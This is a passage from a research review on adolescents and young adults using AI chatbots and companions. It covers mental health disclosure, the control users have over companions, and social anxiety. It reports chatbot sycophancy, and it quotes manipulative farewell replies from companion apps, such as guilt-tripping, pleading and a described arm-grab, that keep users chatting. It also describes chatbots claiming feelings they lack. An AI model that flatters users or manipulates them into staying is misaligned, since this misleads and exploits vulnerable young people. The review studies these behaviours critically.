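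For students, the stigma can come from being seen to need help, whatever the counsellor is like. *Platform shift in mental health support among undergraduates* (Wang, Zang and Xing, 2026) surveyed 904 Chinese students, nearly all of them undergraduates, in January and February 2026. It measured how strongly they intended to switch from campus counsellors to AI, and how this related to privacy concerns, social anxiety and the stigma of mental illness. The link with stigma was about twice as strong as either of the others. The survey measured stigma by asking students whether others would reject or discriminate against them if they found out about the counselling. A chatbot helps here because students can use it without classmates seeing them go to a counsellor's office.

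Wang and colleagues measured everyone once, so they cannot show that stigma came first. Students who scored high on stigma also tended to score high on social anxiety, which makes the two hard to separate. Fear of stigma may draw students towards AI, but their average intention to switch to AI was almost exactly in the middle of the scale. Only 10% thought that AI alone was the most effective kind of support, while 35% chose in-person counselling and 54% a mixture of the two.

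### When young people take mental health problems to AI

In the United States, about as many young people now get mental health support from chatbots as from professionals. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. Of these, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. According to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the share had been 13.1% a year earlier, and 19.8% had received professional counselling.

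Of those who had asked a chatbot for advice, 63% had told nobody. These young people make up about 12% of everyone in the age group. Some were surely hiding it, but others may not have thought it worth mentioning that they asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam. Young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months were more likely than others to ask a chatbot for advice, so for many, the chatbot does not seem to have replaced professional care.

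Surgo Health, an American health research company, and the Jed Foundation, a youth suicide prevention charity, looked more closely at young people who were struggling. Surgo Health surveyed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 in October and November 2025. According to WCBM's *Youth and AI*, about half of them had struggled with their mental health in the previous two years. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 12% of those who had struggled had used generative AI for support. That is only about 80 people, so chance alone could move a result of 50% by about 11 points either way. Some accounts of the survey apply the 12% to the whole sample, which would double the number of users.

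These users seem to have turned to AI more because they lacked a suitable person to talk to than because they generally liked machines. *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care*, by MacPhee and Sgaier, reports that 65% turned to AI because they had nobody they trusted to confide in. It adds that young people were two to three times as likely to use AI if their caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or if they did not know that professional help was possible. Some of these users had therefore already asked a person for help. Many also said that AI was easier to talk to than the people in their lives and that it spared those people a burden. Wanting to spare someone a burden is different from wanting to avoid their judgment, since a daughter may be certain that her mother would be kind and still not want to worry her.

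Half of the users felt neutral or negative about the support, and one in three wished they had not used AI for it. Yet Vilcarino (2026) reports in *How Teens and Young People Use AI Tools for Learning* that 69% in the same survey called it helpful. Both results can be true, because a conversation may help for an evening without solving the problem. One user felt "a little better" but compared the experience to putting a band-aid on "a giant gash". Hepburn reports in *How Are Young People Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health?* that another user said being able to open up felt better than getting advice.

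About a third of the users had no support other than AI, and they were more often neutral or negative about it than those who also had professional help. AI may not be the reason, since people without a counsellor, a supportive parent or the money to travel to a clinic may have had worse problems to begin with, most of which a chatbot cannot solve. Most young people still seem to have someone to turn to, as over 80% go to their parents first for information, according to Hepburn's interview with the survey's lead researcher.

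### The trouble with a listener who seldom objects

A friend who asks "how could you do that" may be hurtful, but they also let the person confiding in them know that someone else was harmed, or that other people will see the matter differently. A listener who never reproaches anyone may withhold this information. The worry is greater with chatbots because of sycophancy, their tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Part of the cause is that companies train their models towards answers that people rate highly, and people often give high ratings to answers that agree with them.

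Uncritical agreement is a particular risk in personal advice because the chatbot usually hears only one side. A girl who writes that her friend has been cold to her all week may not mention what she said about the friend's boyfriend on Sunday. A classmate who knew both girls might bring it up. If the chatbot tends to agree with her instead, she may come away surer that she is right and less willing to apologise.

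Some young users notice when an AI simply agrees with them. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* quotes one respondent to the Surgo Health survey who complained that the AI "didn't challenge me" and "just tells me what I want to hear". Others may not notice. Of the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey who had asked chatbots for mental health advice, 92% found it somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers warn that this may reflect flattery more than the quality of the advice. Both surveys recorded users' impressions and not the chats, so they cannot show how often the chatbots agreed with something they should have questioned.

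Accepting a person does not require agreeing with them, though. A good counsellor can hear a confession without disapproval and then question the plan that follows it. Chatbots can do this at least with facts. One of the South African participants had thought that a pregnant woman with HIV should take PrEP, a medicine for people who do not have the virus. She learned from the AI companion that the right treatment is antiretroviral therapy. She might never have asked a nurse whom she expected to scold her. Correcting someone's view of a quarrel is harder because there is no equivalent of a medical guideline to consult.

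Supporters of a role for AI reply that feeling accepted by a chatbot can be a first step towards telling a person. A teenager who has already put a problem into words may find it easier to tell a parent, and the chatbot can suggest doing so. MacPhee and Sgaier hope for this kind of "bridge to care", though they think current systems often fall short. In their survey, 59% of users said the AI had encouraged them to seek professional or crisis help. The South African companion was designed to refer users to clinics, but Bokolo and colleagues found no significant change in participants' intention to seek HIV care after they used it.

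Relief could also make young people less likely to confide in someone. If a late-night chat eases the pressure that would have driven a girl to knock on her mother's door, her mother may never find out what was troubling her. None of these surveys followed the same young people over time, so they cannot show whether relief more often leads them to confide in others or keeps them from doing so. Psychiatric News' *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* reports that McBain and colleagues think chatbots may help people avoid stigma, but that this privacy carries risks if no clinician or trusted adult knows.

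### Private from whom?

A chat that classmates cannot see is not necessarily private. In the 2014 experiment, participants who believed that Ellie was automatic were less afraid of judgment even when a hidden operator was running her. A teenager's openness with a chatbot is therefore no evidence that nobody else can read the conversation. The 2025 review of conversational software also cites a finding that people disclose more to machines the more they believe the machines are secure, whether or not they are.

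The South African companion let participants use invented names, which they valued. But clinic staff, who had a reason to help, received summaries of the chats and an AI-generated estimate of each user's vulnerability to HIV. Staff could follow up without knowing who the person was, although some wanted firmer identification to avoid duplicate records.

Commercial companions have had fewer limits. Apps need to save messages for a companion to "remember" them, and companies may claim broad rights over what they save. Robb and Mann quote Character.AI's terms of June 2025, which gave the company a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to store, modify and commercialise users' content for any purpose related to Character.AI. The licence was transferable, so another company could acquire it. Robb and Mann warn that companies could keep and use what teenagers had confided even after the teenagers deleted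 their accounts, and they argue that minors cannot meaningfully consent to such terms.

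## What control does an AI companion offer, and does control draw young people to it?

An AI companion lets its user decide when to talk, what to talk about and what sort of character replies. Some young people clearly enjoy this control, but it is much less certain how many choose AI because of it. Journalists usually quote a figure of 58% of British boys, but the survey question that produced it has not been published. Users have less control than it seems, because the company that runs the companion can change or withdraw it at any time.

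### What the user decides

The simplest control an AI companion offers is over timing. A conversation starts when the user opens the app and stops when they close it, even in the middle of an argument, and they can pick it up three days later without explaining where they have been. A friend may be asleep, busy or cross, or may ring at a bad moment and expect an answer. This control goes beyond constant availability, since a helpline may be open all night, but most callers would feel rude hanging up while the volunteer was mid-sentence.

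The user also sets the pace and the subject. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, quote a 19-year-old who would tell his companion that they were about to have an intimate conversation, and the companion would agree. An 18-year-old told them that he did most of the talking and did not really ask how his companion felt. With friends, both people influence the subject, so a boy who calls to complain about an exam may end up listening to his friend talk about a new girlfriend for an hour.

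Users can also choose the companion's character or write it themselves, and add to it later, whereas a human friend has to choose them too. The partners of Chen and Hiniker's participants included a goddess, a celebrity and a professor in the participant's own field. The woman with the professor decided to tell him that she was pregnant, and the two went on to role-play check-ups and shopping for baby clothes.

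Many apps also let the user reject a reply and ask for another. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same conversation can produce a different answer each time. The app leaves the rejected reply out of the text the model uses for later replies. If a boy's joke falls flat, he can keep asking for new replies until the character laughs, or delete the joke and try a better one. With a girl in his class, he couldn't do this because she would remember the first version. He can also delete the whole history and start over with the same character.

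Control of this kind can make the relationship feel worth less. A friend's "yes" to an invitation means something because she could have said no. The woman with the professor kept wondering whether he liked her or was only programmed to, and for a time she barely talked to him. A 22-year-old man reasoned that his companion accepted him unconditionally because he had created her. He then noticed that he wanted a human partner to be "a little more obedient", though he knew this was unrealistic.

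### A study of sixteen AI romances

These accounts come from interviews that Chen and Hiniker held in the spring and summer of 2026. They recruited through posts on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese social network RedNote, and approached people who had written publicly about their AI relationships. Of the 16 participants, aged 18 to 26, half were women and ten were still in their AI relationships. Six used general chatbots such as ChatGPT instead of dedicated companion apps. The participants are probably the same people whose chat histories Chen and Hiniker used in their paper on companions' manipulative messages, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

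Each interview lasted about an hour. Twelve participants then had a week to look back through their chats and choose screenshots of key moments, such as the start of the relationship or a quarrel. The researchers call this a diary, though participants did not write daily entries. A thirteenth participant shared a full chat log. The study therefore records what people remembered and chose to share.

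Chen and Hiniker found that the relationships tended to pass through four stages. People started one when they were lonely, in conflict with their family, unhappy in love or stressed about exams, and some wanted to try out a fantasy. The relationship deepened because the companion was always there, took little effort and could not be burdened by their problems. Participants began to text it from breakfast to bedtime and plan a future with it, often hiding it from friends out of shame.

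In the third stage, 13 of the 16 had conflicts with their companion, and seven broke up with it. Some lost patience when it forgot things, and others no longer needed it once exams were over or a heartbreak had healed. One woman broke up with hers because it could discuss a film but could not watch one with her. In the last stage, five of the seven went back, often because they were lonely. Others kept the chatbot but stopped treating it as a partner.

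Chen and Hiniker did not identify control as a theme, but it appears in participants' wish to explore a fantasy and their enjoyment of a relationship that takes little effort. Their accounts of how the relationships began are mostly about loneliness and family trouble, so control seems to have been more a reason to stay than a reason to start.

Most of them thought the relationship had been good for them. One woman called hers a "trial run" and said her companion's pep talks helped her make friends when she started college. Another learned to say so when she was upset instead of exploding later. Several had a clearer idea of what they wanted in a human partner, such as someone who listens, or what they would avoid, such as possessiveness.

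The drawbacks often affected the same people. The woman with the trial run stopped joining calls with her friends while she was texting her companion every night. Another participant said she had become more patient with other people's anger but had lost some of her ability to comfort them, because she was used to being comforted herself. One woman was less interested in talking to her boyfriend. The woman with the professor thought she could now accept a marriage without love, since she had already had her ideal relationship. She compared going without him to coming off drugs. A young man stopped his anxiety medication and left therapy, which he counted as a success. Chen and Hiniker note that such a decision is usually best made with a therapist.

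The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the companions caused any of this. The woman who made friends at college might have made them anyway. Recruitment also favoured people who talk about their AI relationships online, and someone who got bored with a companion after a week would probably not have volunteered.

### What boys in the United Kingdom said

The usual statistic on control is that 58% of boys find an AI relationship easier because they can "control the conversation". Royle's *Teen boys are choosing AI girlfriends over real ones* (*Fortune*, April 2026) attributes it to Male Allies UK, an organisation that encourages men to support gender equality at work. Fike's *Gen Alpha Boys Are Ditching Real Girls for AI Companions* (*Vice*, June 2026) repeats it. Neither article gives the survey question, and Male Allies UK's own account of the survey, *Boys and Bots* (2026),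 does not include the figure. The figure may come from an unpublished part of the survey, but outsiders cannot check what the boys were asked.

The survey of 1,018 boys aged 12 to 16 across the United Kingdom ran online from 20 to 23 January 2026. It had 11 questions, and Male Allies UK has not published their wording. The closest published result to the 58% is that 50% of boys valued "deciding when to engage". Of the boys surveyed, 54% cited the absence of expectations or pressure, and 49% thought AI was easier than dating.

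Male Allies UK presents these three percentages as the reasons why 20% of the boys knew someone with an AI girlfriend or boyfriend. Most of the boys were therefore probably explaining why somebody else might want one. It is also unclear whether all the boys answered or only those who knew such a person. If only those boys answered, the 50% would be about 100 of roughly 200 boys. The answers are still informative about what boys find attractive, but they don't show what draws users in.

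Other results from the survey are also easy to misread. The report's headline is that 85% of boys have talked to a chatbot, but according to the text below it, that figure includes boys who only know someone who has. The survey also found that 36% preferred speaking to AI over friends and family "at times", rising to 43% of 16-year-olds. A boy who once asked a chatbot about puberty to avoid asking his father could truthfully agree with that.

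An earlier survey by the same organisation found less enthusiasm. For *The Voice of the Boys* (2025), the founder of Male Allies UK visited schools in England, Scotland and Wales during the 2024–25 school year and gave 1,032 boys a paper questionnaire. One of its 21 questions concerned AI: "Would you be open to having an AI friend?" Of the boys, 13% answered yes and 55% no, leaving about a third who chose "maybe". None of the questions was about control. Male Allies UK warns in the report that boys who design a girlfriend down to her demeanour will not learn to hear "no", but it did not measure this. The two surveys' questions and methods differ too much to show a change over time.

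The boys' comments in the 2026 report support the idea that control appeals to some of them. One thought AI girlfriends were embarrassing but could see the attraction of "being able to design her to look exactly how you want". Another stopped using a chatbot when it suggested things that felt wrong to him.

In the American survey by Robb and Mann, control was not among the reasons that companion users gave. The nearest was that companions are always available. The measured evidence on control is limited to one set of British percentages, probably about other people's relationships, and one figure without a source. The rest comes from interviews with a few users and from commentators. A professor's phrase in Royle's article, "maximum control, zero rejection", has been widely repeated, but the academics she names work on AI or at business schools, and none of them presents data on teenagers.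 A better survey would ask users about their own companions and list control among the possible reasons for using them. An experiment could give only some users the button that replaces a reply and compare how often each group comes back.

### What the company decides

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants opened her app and found part of her conversation missing. After she updated the app, the chat would not open, and she later learned that she might never get it back. Another woman's companion, which ran on Claude, had promised to love her forever. Its replies grew cooler after Anthropic, which makes Claude, tightened its safety rules. When she objected that it had not been like this before, it answered that "they can fine-tune my parameters at any time". She then asked whether it was being dishonest.

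Many users react to such changes as a loss. De Freitas describes a study that compared Reddit posts before and after two updates, Replika's removal of erotic role-play and OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both led to complaints, but Replika users expressed more sadness. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that coping with updates and loss was one of six main themes in the most popular posts on the Reddit forum they studied, though such forums probably attract the most attached users. In the most drastic change, Character.AI ended open-ended chats for all users under 18, including those attached to a companion.

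Companies also decide what costs money. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined six companion apps. Five sold premium extras and three carried advertising. A company can start charging for a feature a user relies on, and it can earn more from longer sessions.

Some young people would like companies to use this power more. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who had to shut her phone in a drawer to get any studying done, wanted help limiting her use. Another had chosen a companion that a stranger modelled on a possessive character from a novel she had not read. She asked for filters on what such characters could say. But restrictions do not always hold. An 18-year-old's companion kept telling her to love someone in the real world, but after she pleaded with it for three or four days, it agreed to be her partner.

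### When the user says goodbye

Users seem to control when a conversation ends, since anyone can close an app. De Freitas and colleagues tested whether companions make leaving harder. They first confirmed that people say goodbye to chatbots, finding farewells in about 12% of conversations on Flourish, a wellbeing app, and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

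The researchers then collected 200 replies to farewells from each of the six apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and announced that it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss or described grabbing their arm. They judged none of the replies on Flourish manipulative, but the share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.AI and 14% on Chai, an average of 37% across those five apps.

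De Freitas and colleagues conclude that these replies are default behaviour in the apps, because the replies appeared after such a short chat. But on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users write many of the characters on Character.AI, so a clingy goodbye could come from the character's description. The result for Flourish still shows that a company can build a companion that lets people leave.

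To test whether the messages work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults, with an average age of 42, chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Each participant then had to send a goodbye and received one of six replies at random.

| Jessie's reply | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
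| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the friendly goodbye. The paper's summary reports up to 14 times more engagement, which amounts to a little over three messages and about 80 seconds. People stayed out of curiosity when Jessie had "one more thing" to say, and the other replies made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even when the chatbot had just described grabbing them.

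In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. But the participants had no history with Jessie and said goodbye only because the researchers told them to. A teenager who has confided in a companion for months might find it harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore the pleading.

In De Freitas's final experiment, 1,137 adults who read the replies rated the "one more thing" message as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it made them no more likely to want to quit the app or warn others about it. They seem to have noticed the manipulation and not minded it much. This differs slightly from his claim to Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at noticing manipulation when it works through curiosity.

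Some users even want a companion to resist them. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, angry with her AI partner, told him she was going to bed and wished him goodnight. He wished her goodnight back, which upset her more.

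## Are socially anxious young people more drawn to AI companions?

Socially anxious people tend to rely on chatbots more than others do and to trust them slightly more, but few of the studies that found this included teenagers. Most were one-time surveys of Chinese adults or university students. In a survey of people who already used companion apps, social anxiety barely predicted whether they meant to keep using them after researchers controlled for how useful, enjoyable and trustworthy they found the apps. The best evidence on younger adolescents is an American experiment, in which those who preferred a chatbot that talks like a friend were more anxious in general than those who preferred a plainer one. Researchers have not settled whether chatbots ease social anxiety. South Korean students became slightly less anxious over four weeks with a chatbot, while Chinese students who felt well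 supported by AI were slightly more anxious two months later.

### Why a chatbot might feel safer

Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues explain in *Anna vs. Judith* (2026) that socially anxious people avoid company because they tend to believe they will behave awkwardly, with disastrous results such as rejection or a loss of status. The paper cites estimates that about 10.7% of people have social anxiety disorder at some point in their lives and that it usually begins in childhood or adolescence.

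Anything that reduces the chance of a bad impression should appeal to someone who thinks this way. A girl who dreads phoning a classmate can send a message instead, which gives her time to choose her words and hides her shaking voice. In the 2000s, the communication researcher Scott Caplan developed this idea as a preference for online social interaction, the belief that one is "safer, more efficacious, more confident, and more comfortable" with people online than face to face. *Using the Internet to Cope With Emotional Problems*, a study of adolescents in 18 countries, quotes this definition and describes the rest of his theory, in which anxious or lonely people go online for comfort and feel better. This may raise their confidence, but they may also start to use the internet compulsively and neglect their schoolwork, family and friends.

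Later research on social media gave this theory some support. *The uses and abuses of Facebook*, a review of studies of Facebook addiction, describes one in which a preference for online interaction and the use of Facebook to improve one's mood together explained 35% of the variation in how poorly people controlled their Facebook use. But socially anxious people may gain little from online contact. *The effect of social media dependence on the perceived academic performance*, a study of university students in Cameroon, cites meta-analyses in which extraverts used social media to widen their circle, while socially anxious people used it to make up for what they lacked offline and got few social benefits.

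Caplan's theory was about people talking to other people online. A shy boy who made a friend on a gaming forum in 2005 could still annoy that friend, lose him or eventually meet him. With an AI companion there is no other person to judge the boy, so the theory predicts a stronger attraction. But the companion cannot become a friend he meets in person, which was one way online contact could help.

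People may also fear being judged by chatbots. *The roles of verbal socialness and visual anthropomorphism* (2025), a thesis from City University of Hong Kong on mental health chatbots, found that the more of a mind people saw in a chatbot, the closer they felt to it, but also the more they feared that it would think badly of them. A companion that seems more human could therefore be both more appealing and more intimidating to an anxious user.

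Hu, Mao and Kim (2023), in *How social anxiety leads to problematic use of conversational AI*, surveyed 516 users with an average age of 27 and found that more socially anxious users had more problematic use. Loneliness and brooding accounted for part of this link. Anxious users were lonelier, lonelier users brooded more on their worries, and those who brooded more had more problematic use. The link was also stronger among people who saw more of a mind in the AI. According to PsyPost's *People with social anxiety more likely to become overdependent* (2023), all the participants were Chinese, and the design could not show cause and effect. The study appeared in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, so it probably describes people using older assistants that were much worse at conversation.

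### Three surveys from 2026

Three Chinese surveys measured this link with newer chatbots, but only one sampled students. *Exploring the psychological factors influencing intention to use AI virtual companions* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who already used companion apps. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) surveyed university students in south-west China. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* (Shen, Liu and Yan, 2026) surveyed adults who had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT in the previous six months.

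| Survey | Who answered | Measure of social anxiety | What the researchers compared it with | Size of the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 712 companion app users aged 18 to 55, of whom 37% were 18 to 25 | 3 questions about shyness | Intention to keep using companions, use them more and recommend them | β = 0.069 (not significant) |
| Li and colleagues | 501 students, average age 21 | 13-item Interaction Anxiety Scale | Trust in machines | r = 0.22 |
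| Shen and colleagues | 395 adult chatbot users | 6-item Social Interaction Anxiety Scale | Dependence on chatbots | r = 0.62 |

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the differences in one measure that the other can account for. Social anxiety accounts for about 5% of the differences in students' trust in machines and about 39% of those in adults' dependence on chatbots. The β in the first row is the link that remains with several other measures held constant, so it isn't directly comparable with the two r values.

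Among the companion app users, social anxiety had a simple correlation of 0.31 with the intention to keep using companions, which is larger than the correlation Li and colleagues found for trust. The link nearly vanished when Sun and colleagues also took account of how useful, enjoyable, trustworthy, human-like and easy to use people found the apps. But anxious users also tended to find companions more useful, with a correlation of 0.44. Perhaps social anxiety makes a companion more useful to someone, and its usefulness makes them want to keep it. If so, holding usefulness constant hides most of the influence of anxiety. Sun and colleagues tested only for a direct link between anxiety and the intention to keep using companions.

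The survey included only people who had already used a companion app, so it can't show whether shy people are more likely to try one. Its questions on social anxiety, such as whether respondents avoided talking to people they didn't know, would also pick up ordinary shyness.

The link that Li and colleagues found was small. A student who scored 10 points higher on the anxiety scale, which runs from 13 to 65, would on average score 2.5 points higher on a trust scale that runs from 12 to 84. Li and colleagues attribute about 69% of this link to perceived intelligence, because more anxious students rated chatbots as more intelligent and students who did so trusted them more. But ratings of intelligence and trust had a correlation of 0.80, and the intelligence questionnaire asked about usefulness and security, among other things. The two scales probably measure much the same attitude, so one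 is a poor explanation of the other.

Another of their results fits the Hong Kong thesis better. Anxious students rated chatbots as more intelligent only if they saw little human personality in them. Among students who saw chatbots as very human-like, anxiety made no significant difference, perhaps because a chatbot that seems like a person reminds anxious students of the difficulties of dealing with people.

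The strongest of the three links needs the most caution. Shen and colleagues measured dependence with eight questions about relying on chatbots for information, emotional support and everyday decisions. Someone who asks ChatGPT what to cook each night could get a fairly high score without having a personal conversation, so they treat a high score as heavy reliance, not addiction. Respondents also answered all the questions in one sitting, on the same seven-point scale of agreement. People who tend to agree with statements will score high on both anxiety and dependence, which exaggerates the correlation. Shen and colleagues checked for this problem and found no sign that it was severe, but they note that such checks cannot rule it out.

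### Why one survey cannot show what came first

Shen and colleagues also asked whether dependence on chatbots might help explain why socially anxious people are less resilient (less able to recover from setbacks). They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things passes through a third.

Each additional point of social anxiety went with 0.601 more points of chatbot dependence. Among people with the same level of anxiety, each additional point of dependence went with 0.117 fewer points of resilience. If the assumed order is right (anxiety, then dependence, then resilience), one more point of anxiety lowers resilience by 0.601 × 0.117 = 0.070 points through dependence. In total, each additional point of anxiety went with 0.643 fewer points of resilience, so dependence accounts for about 11% of the link. The remaining 0.573 points do not pass through dependence.

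The researchers had to choose the order of the variables for this calculation, and the data would fit a different order equally well. Suppose dependence on chatbots comes first and makes people more anxious, because they get less practice with others, and the anxiety then lowers their resilience. The two versions can be compared using standardised figures, which put all the measures on the same scale. The path from dependence to anxiety is 0.623 and the path from anxiety to resilience is −0.640, so their product is −0.399. The total link between dependence and resilience is −0.525, so anxiety would account for 76% of it.

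In the first version, chatbots are a small part of anxious people's difficulties, while in the second they cause much of the anxiety. Both versions use the same three correlations from the same 395 people, and the survey gives no reason to prefer either. A common cause, such as a history of bullying, could also explain all three correlations. Shen and colleagues describe their result as a statistical association, not a cause.

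*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a longitudinal study of Chinese adolescents in which those who were more anxious or depressed later became more dependent on AI, but those who were more dependent on AI did not later have worse mental health. This supports the social compensation hypothesis. But the study looked at anxiety in general, which includes worries about exams, health or money as well as social anxiety.

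### An experiment with 11- to 15-year-olds

How a companion speaks may matter as much as the fact that no one is judging. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested this in *I am here for you* with 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 and one parent of each. They registered their plan beforehand, which makes it harder to choose analyses later that give the desired result. Half of the adolescents were boys, 94% had used an AI chatbot, and 58% had used a companion app.

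Each participant read two conversations between a student and a chatbot. In both, the student is upset because classmates ignored their ideas during a group project, and the chatbot encourages the student to speak to the group. GPT-4.5 wrote the conversations, which were 175 and 179 words long. In one, the chatbot had a relational style. It claimed to care, offered to listen at any time and told the student, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it had what the researchers call a transparent style. It was polite and supportive, but it mentioned that AI does not experience feelings and referred to what many students go through. Kim, Xie and Yang randomised the order in which participants read the two.

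Afterwards, 169 of the 284 adolescents preferred the relational chatbot and 35 the transparent one. Another 49 liked them equally, 27 wanted to chat with neither and four were unsure. The researchers excluded the last two groups when they reported that 67% preferred the relational chatbot and 14% the transparent one. Parents, who chose on their child's behalf, were more cautious, but 53% still preferred the relational chatbot, while 29% preferred the transparent one.

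The adolescents rated both chatbots from 1 to 5.

| What they rated | Relational style | Transparent style |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The two chatbot styles differed most in emotional closeness. Because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant in their adjusted analysis, Kim, Xie and Yang conclude that the styles seemed equally helpful. This is doubtful, since the gap in helpfulness was 0.41 points, larger than the 0.31-point gap in trust, which they count as real. The adolescents may have found the friendlier chatbot more helpful too.

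The two conversations differed in more than the claim to have feelings. The transparent chatbot called itself "it" and cited research, which few people would do when comforting a 12-year-old, while the relational one praised the student for being brave. Some adolescents may have preferred the warmer, more natural writing. The experiment did not include a chatbot that was warm and also honest about being a machine, which might have done as well as the relational one. That possibility matters for New York's coming ban on companion chatbots that tell under-18s they have emotions.

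Kim, Xie and Yang then compared the adolescents who preferred each style, using standard American questionnaires with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Parents reported poorer family relationships for adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot than for those who preferred the transparent one (46.6 against 51.9). They also reported that the relational group had poorer relationships with peers than adolescents who liked both chatbots equally, by about four points. In the adolescents' own answers, the relational group reported more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) than the transparent group. Depression did not differ significantly. Social isolation scores were somewhat higher in the relational group, but no difference between any two groups was significant.

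The difference in anxiety is fairly large, but it does not show that the relational chatbot attracted unusually anxious adolescents. Those who preferred it averaged 51.3, close to the norm of 50, while the 35 who preferred the transparent chatbot were much calmer than average. Kim, Xie and Yang's abstract also reports that the relational group was more stressed and anxious than those who liked both styles, but the detailed results show no significant difference between those two groups. The difference in anxiety therefore depends heavily on the 35 adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot.

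The researchers randomised the order of the conversations but could not randomise anyone's family life or anxiety, so this part of the study is a single survey like the others. Unhappy relationships at home may make a friendly chatbot more attractive, or temperament may affect both. The questionnaire measured general anxiety, such as feeling tense or finding it hard to relax, rather than fear of other people's judgment.

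The main limit of the experiment is that participants read a conversation of at most twelve messages about someone else's problem, instead of talking to a chatbot about their own. A 13-year-old who tells a chatbot about her classmates for three weeks might grow attached to its promises to be there, or she might begin to find them hollow. Kim, Xie and Yang can show which style appeals to adolescents at first, but not which one they come to depend on.

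### Avoidance and exposure

Clinicians worry about avoidance because it relieves anxiety so well in the short run. Suppose a boy is afraid to sit with his classmates at lunch and goes to the library instead. He feels relieved at once, which makes him more likely to go there again the next day. He never finds out that his classmates would have made room for him, so he is just as afraid at the end of the school year.

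Exposure therapy reverses this. The patient and therapist rank the situations the patient fears by difficulty. The boy's list might start with greeting the bus driver, then asking a classmate about homework, with lunch near the end. He repeats each step until it frightens him less, then moves on to the next. In imaginal exposure, he first pictures the situation repeatedly and in detail. As their anxiety fades, people gradually avoid less. The treatment works, but it is hard to face. *Investigating “Another Me” digital twin technology*, a study of people with social anxiety, puts the dropout rate at 15% to 25%.

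A socially anxious boy could use an AI companion to avoid people or to practise approaching them. If he spends lunch in the library with a Character.AI character, it has made avoidance more pleasant. If he practises asking "Is this seat free?" on a chatbot the night before and asks a classmate the next day, the chatbot has given him an easier first step. The two conversations could be equally long and comforting, so his time on the app would not show which was happening.

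Practice with a chatbot cannot test the fear itself. A boy who is afraid of what his classmates will think learns nothing about their opinions from a chatbot's friendly reply, so exposure has to involve people at some point.

Several teams have built chatbots to help socially anxious people start practising the situations they fear. *VChatter* (2025) describes a system in which one AI agent acts as a therapist and plans the exercises, while two others play the people in increasingly demanding situations. Ten people tried it for six days and reported less social anxiety, isolation and avoidance. In *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (2026), 19 people with symptoms of social anxiety tested a chatbot that writes vivid scripts of feared situations for them to imagine. Most wanted to practise common situations, such as parties and job interviews,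 and found the scripts helpful preparation. Both studies were small tests of whether the idea is practical, and they cannot show how much the chatbots themselves helped.

The digital twin study went further by having participants talk to a stranger face to face. Researchers randomly assigned 32 people with social anxiety, and 30 finished the study. In the intervention, people watched a simulation made with a digital double before the conversation. The results suggest that watching it made them less tense beforehand, though the researchers caution that they cannot separate the effect of the technology from that of the whole procedure. Feeling calmer before one conversation also does not show a lasting change in how someone lives.

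### Trials that measured social anxiety

*Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial closest to ordinary companion use, which took place in South Korea and had no control group. The researchers asked university students to chat with Luda Lee at least three times a week for four weeks in autumn 2023. Luda is a commercial chatbot with the character of a 22-year-old female student, and is meant for friendship, not therapy. The 176 students who completed the study had an average age of 23, and none had used Luda before. The researchers excluded applicants with suicidal thoughts.

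The students' average score on the Liebowitz Social Anxiety Scale, which measures how much people fear and avoid everyday social situations, fell from 25.3 to 24.4 after two weeks and 23.2 after four. The total fall was statistically significant but small, about 0.15 standard deviations. Loneliness also fell, but general anxiety, stress and depression did not change significantly.

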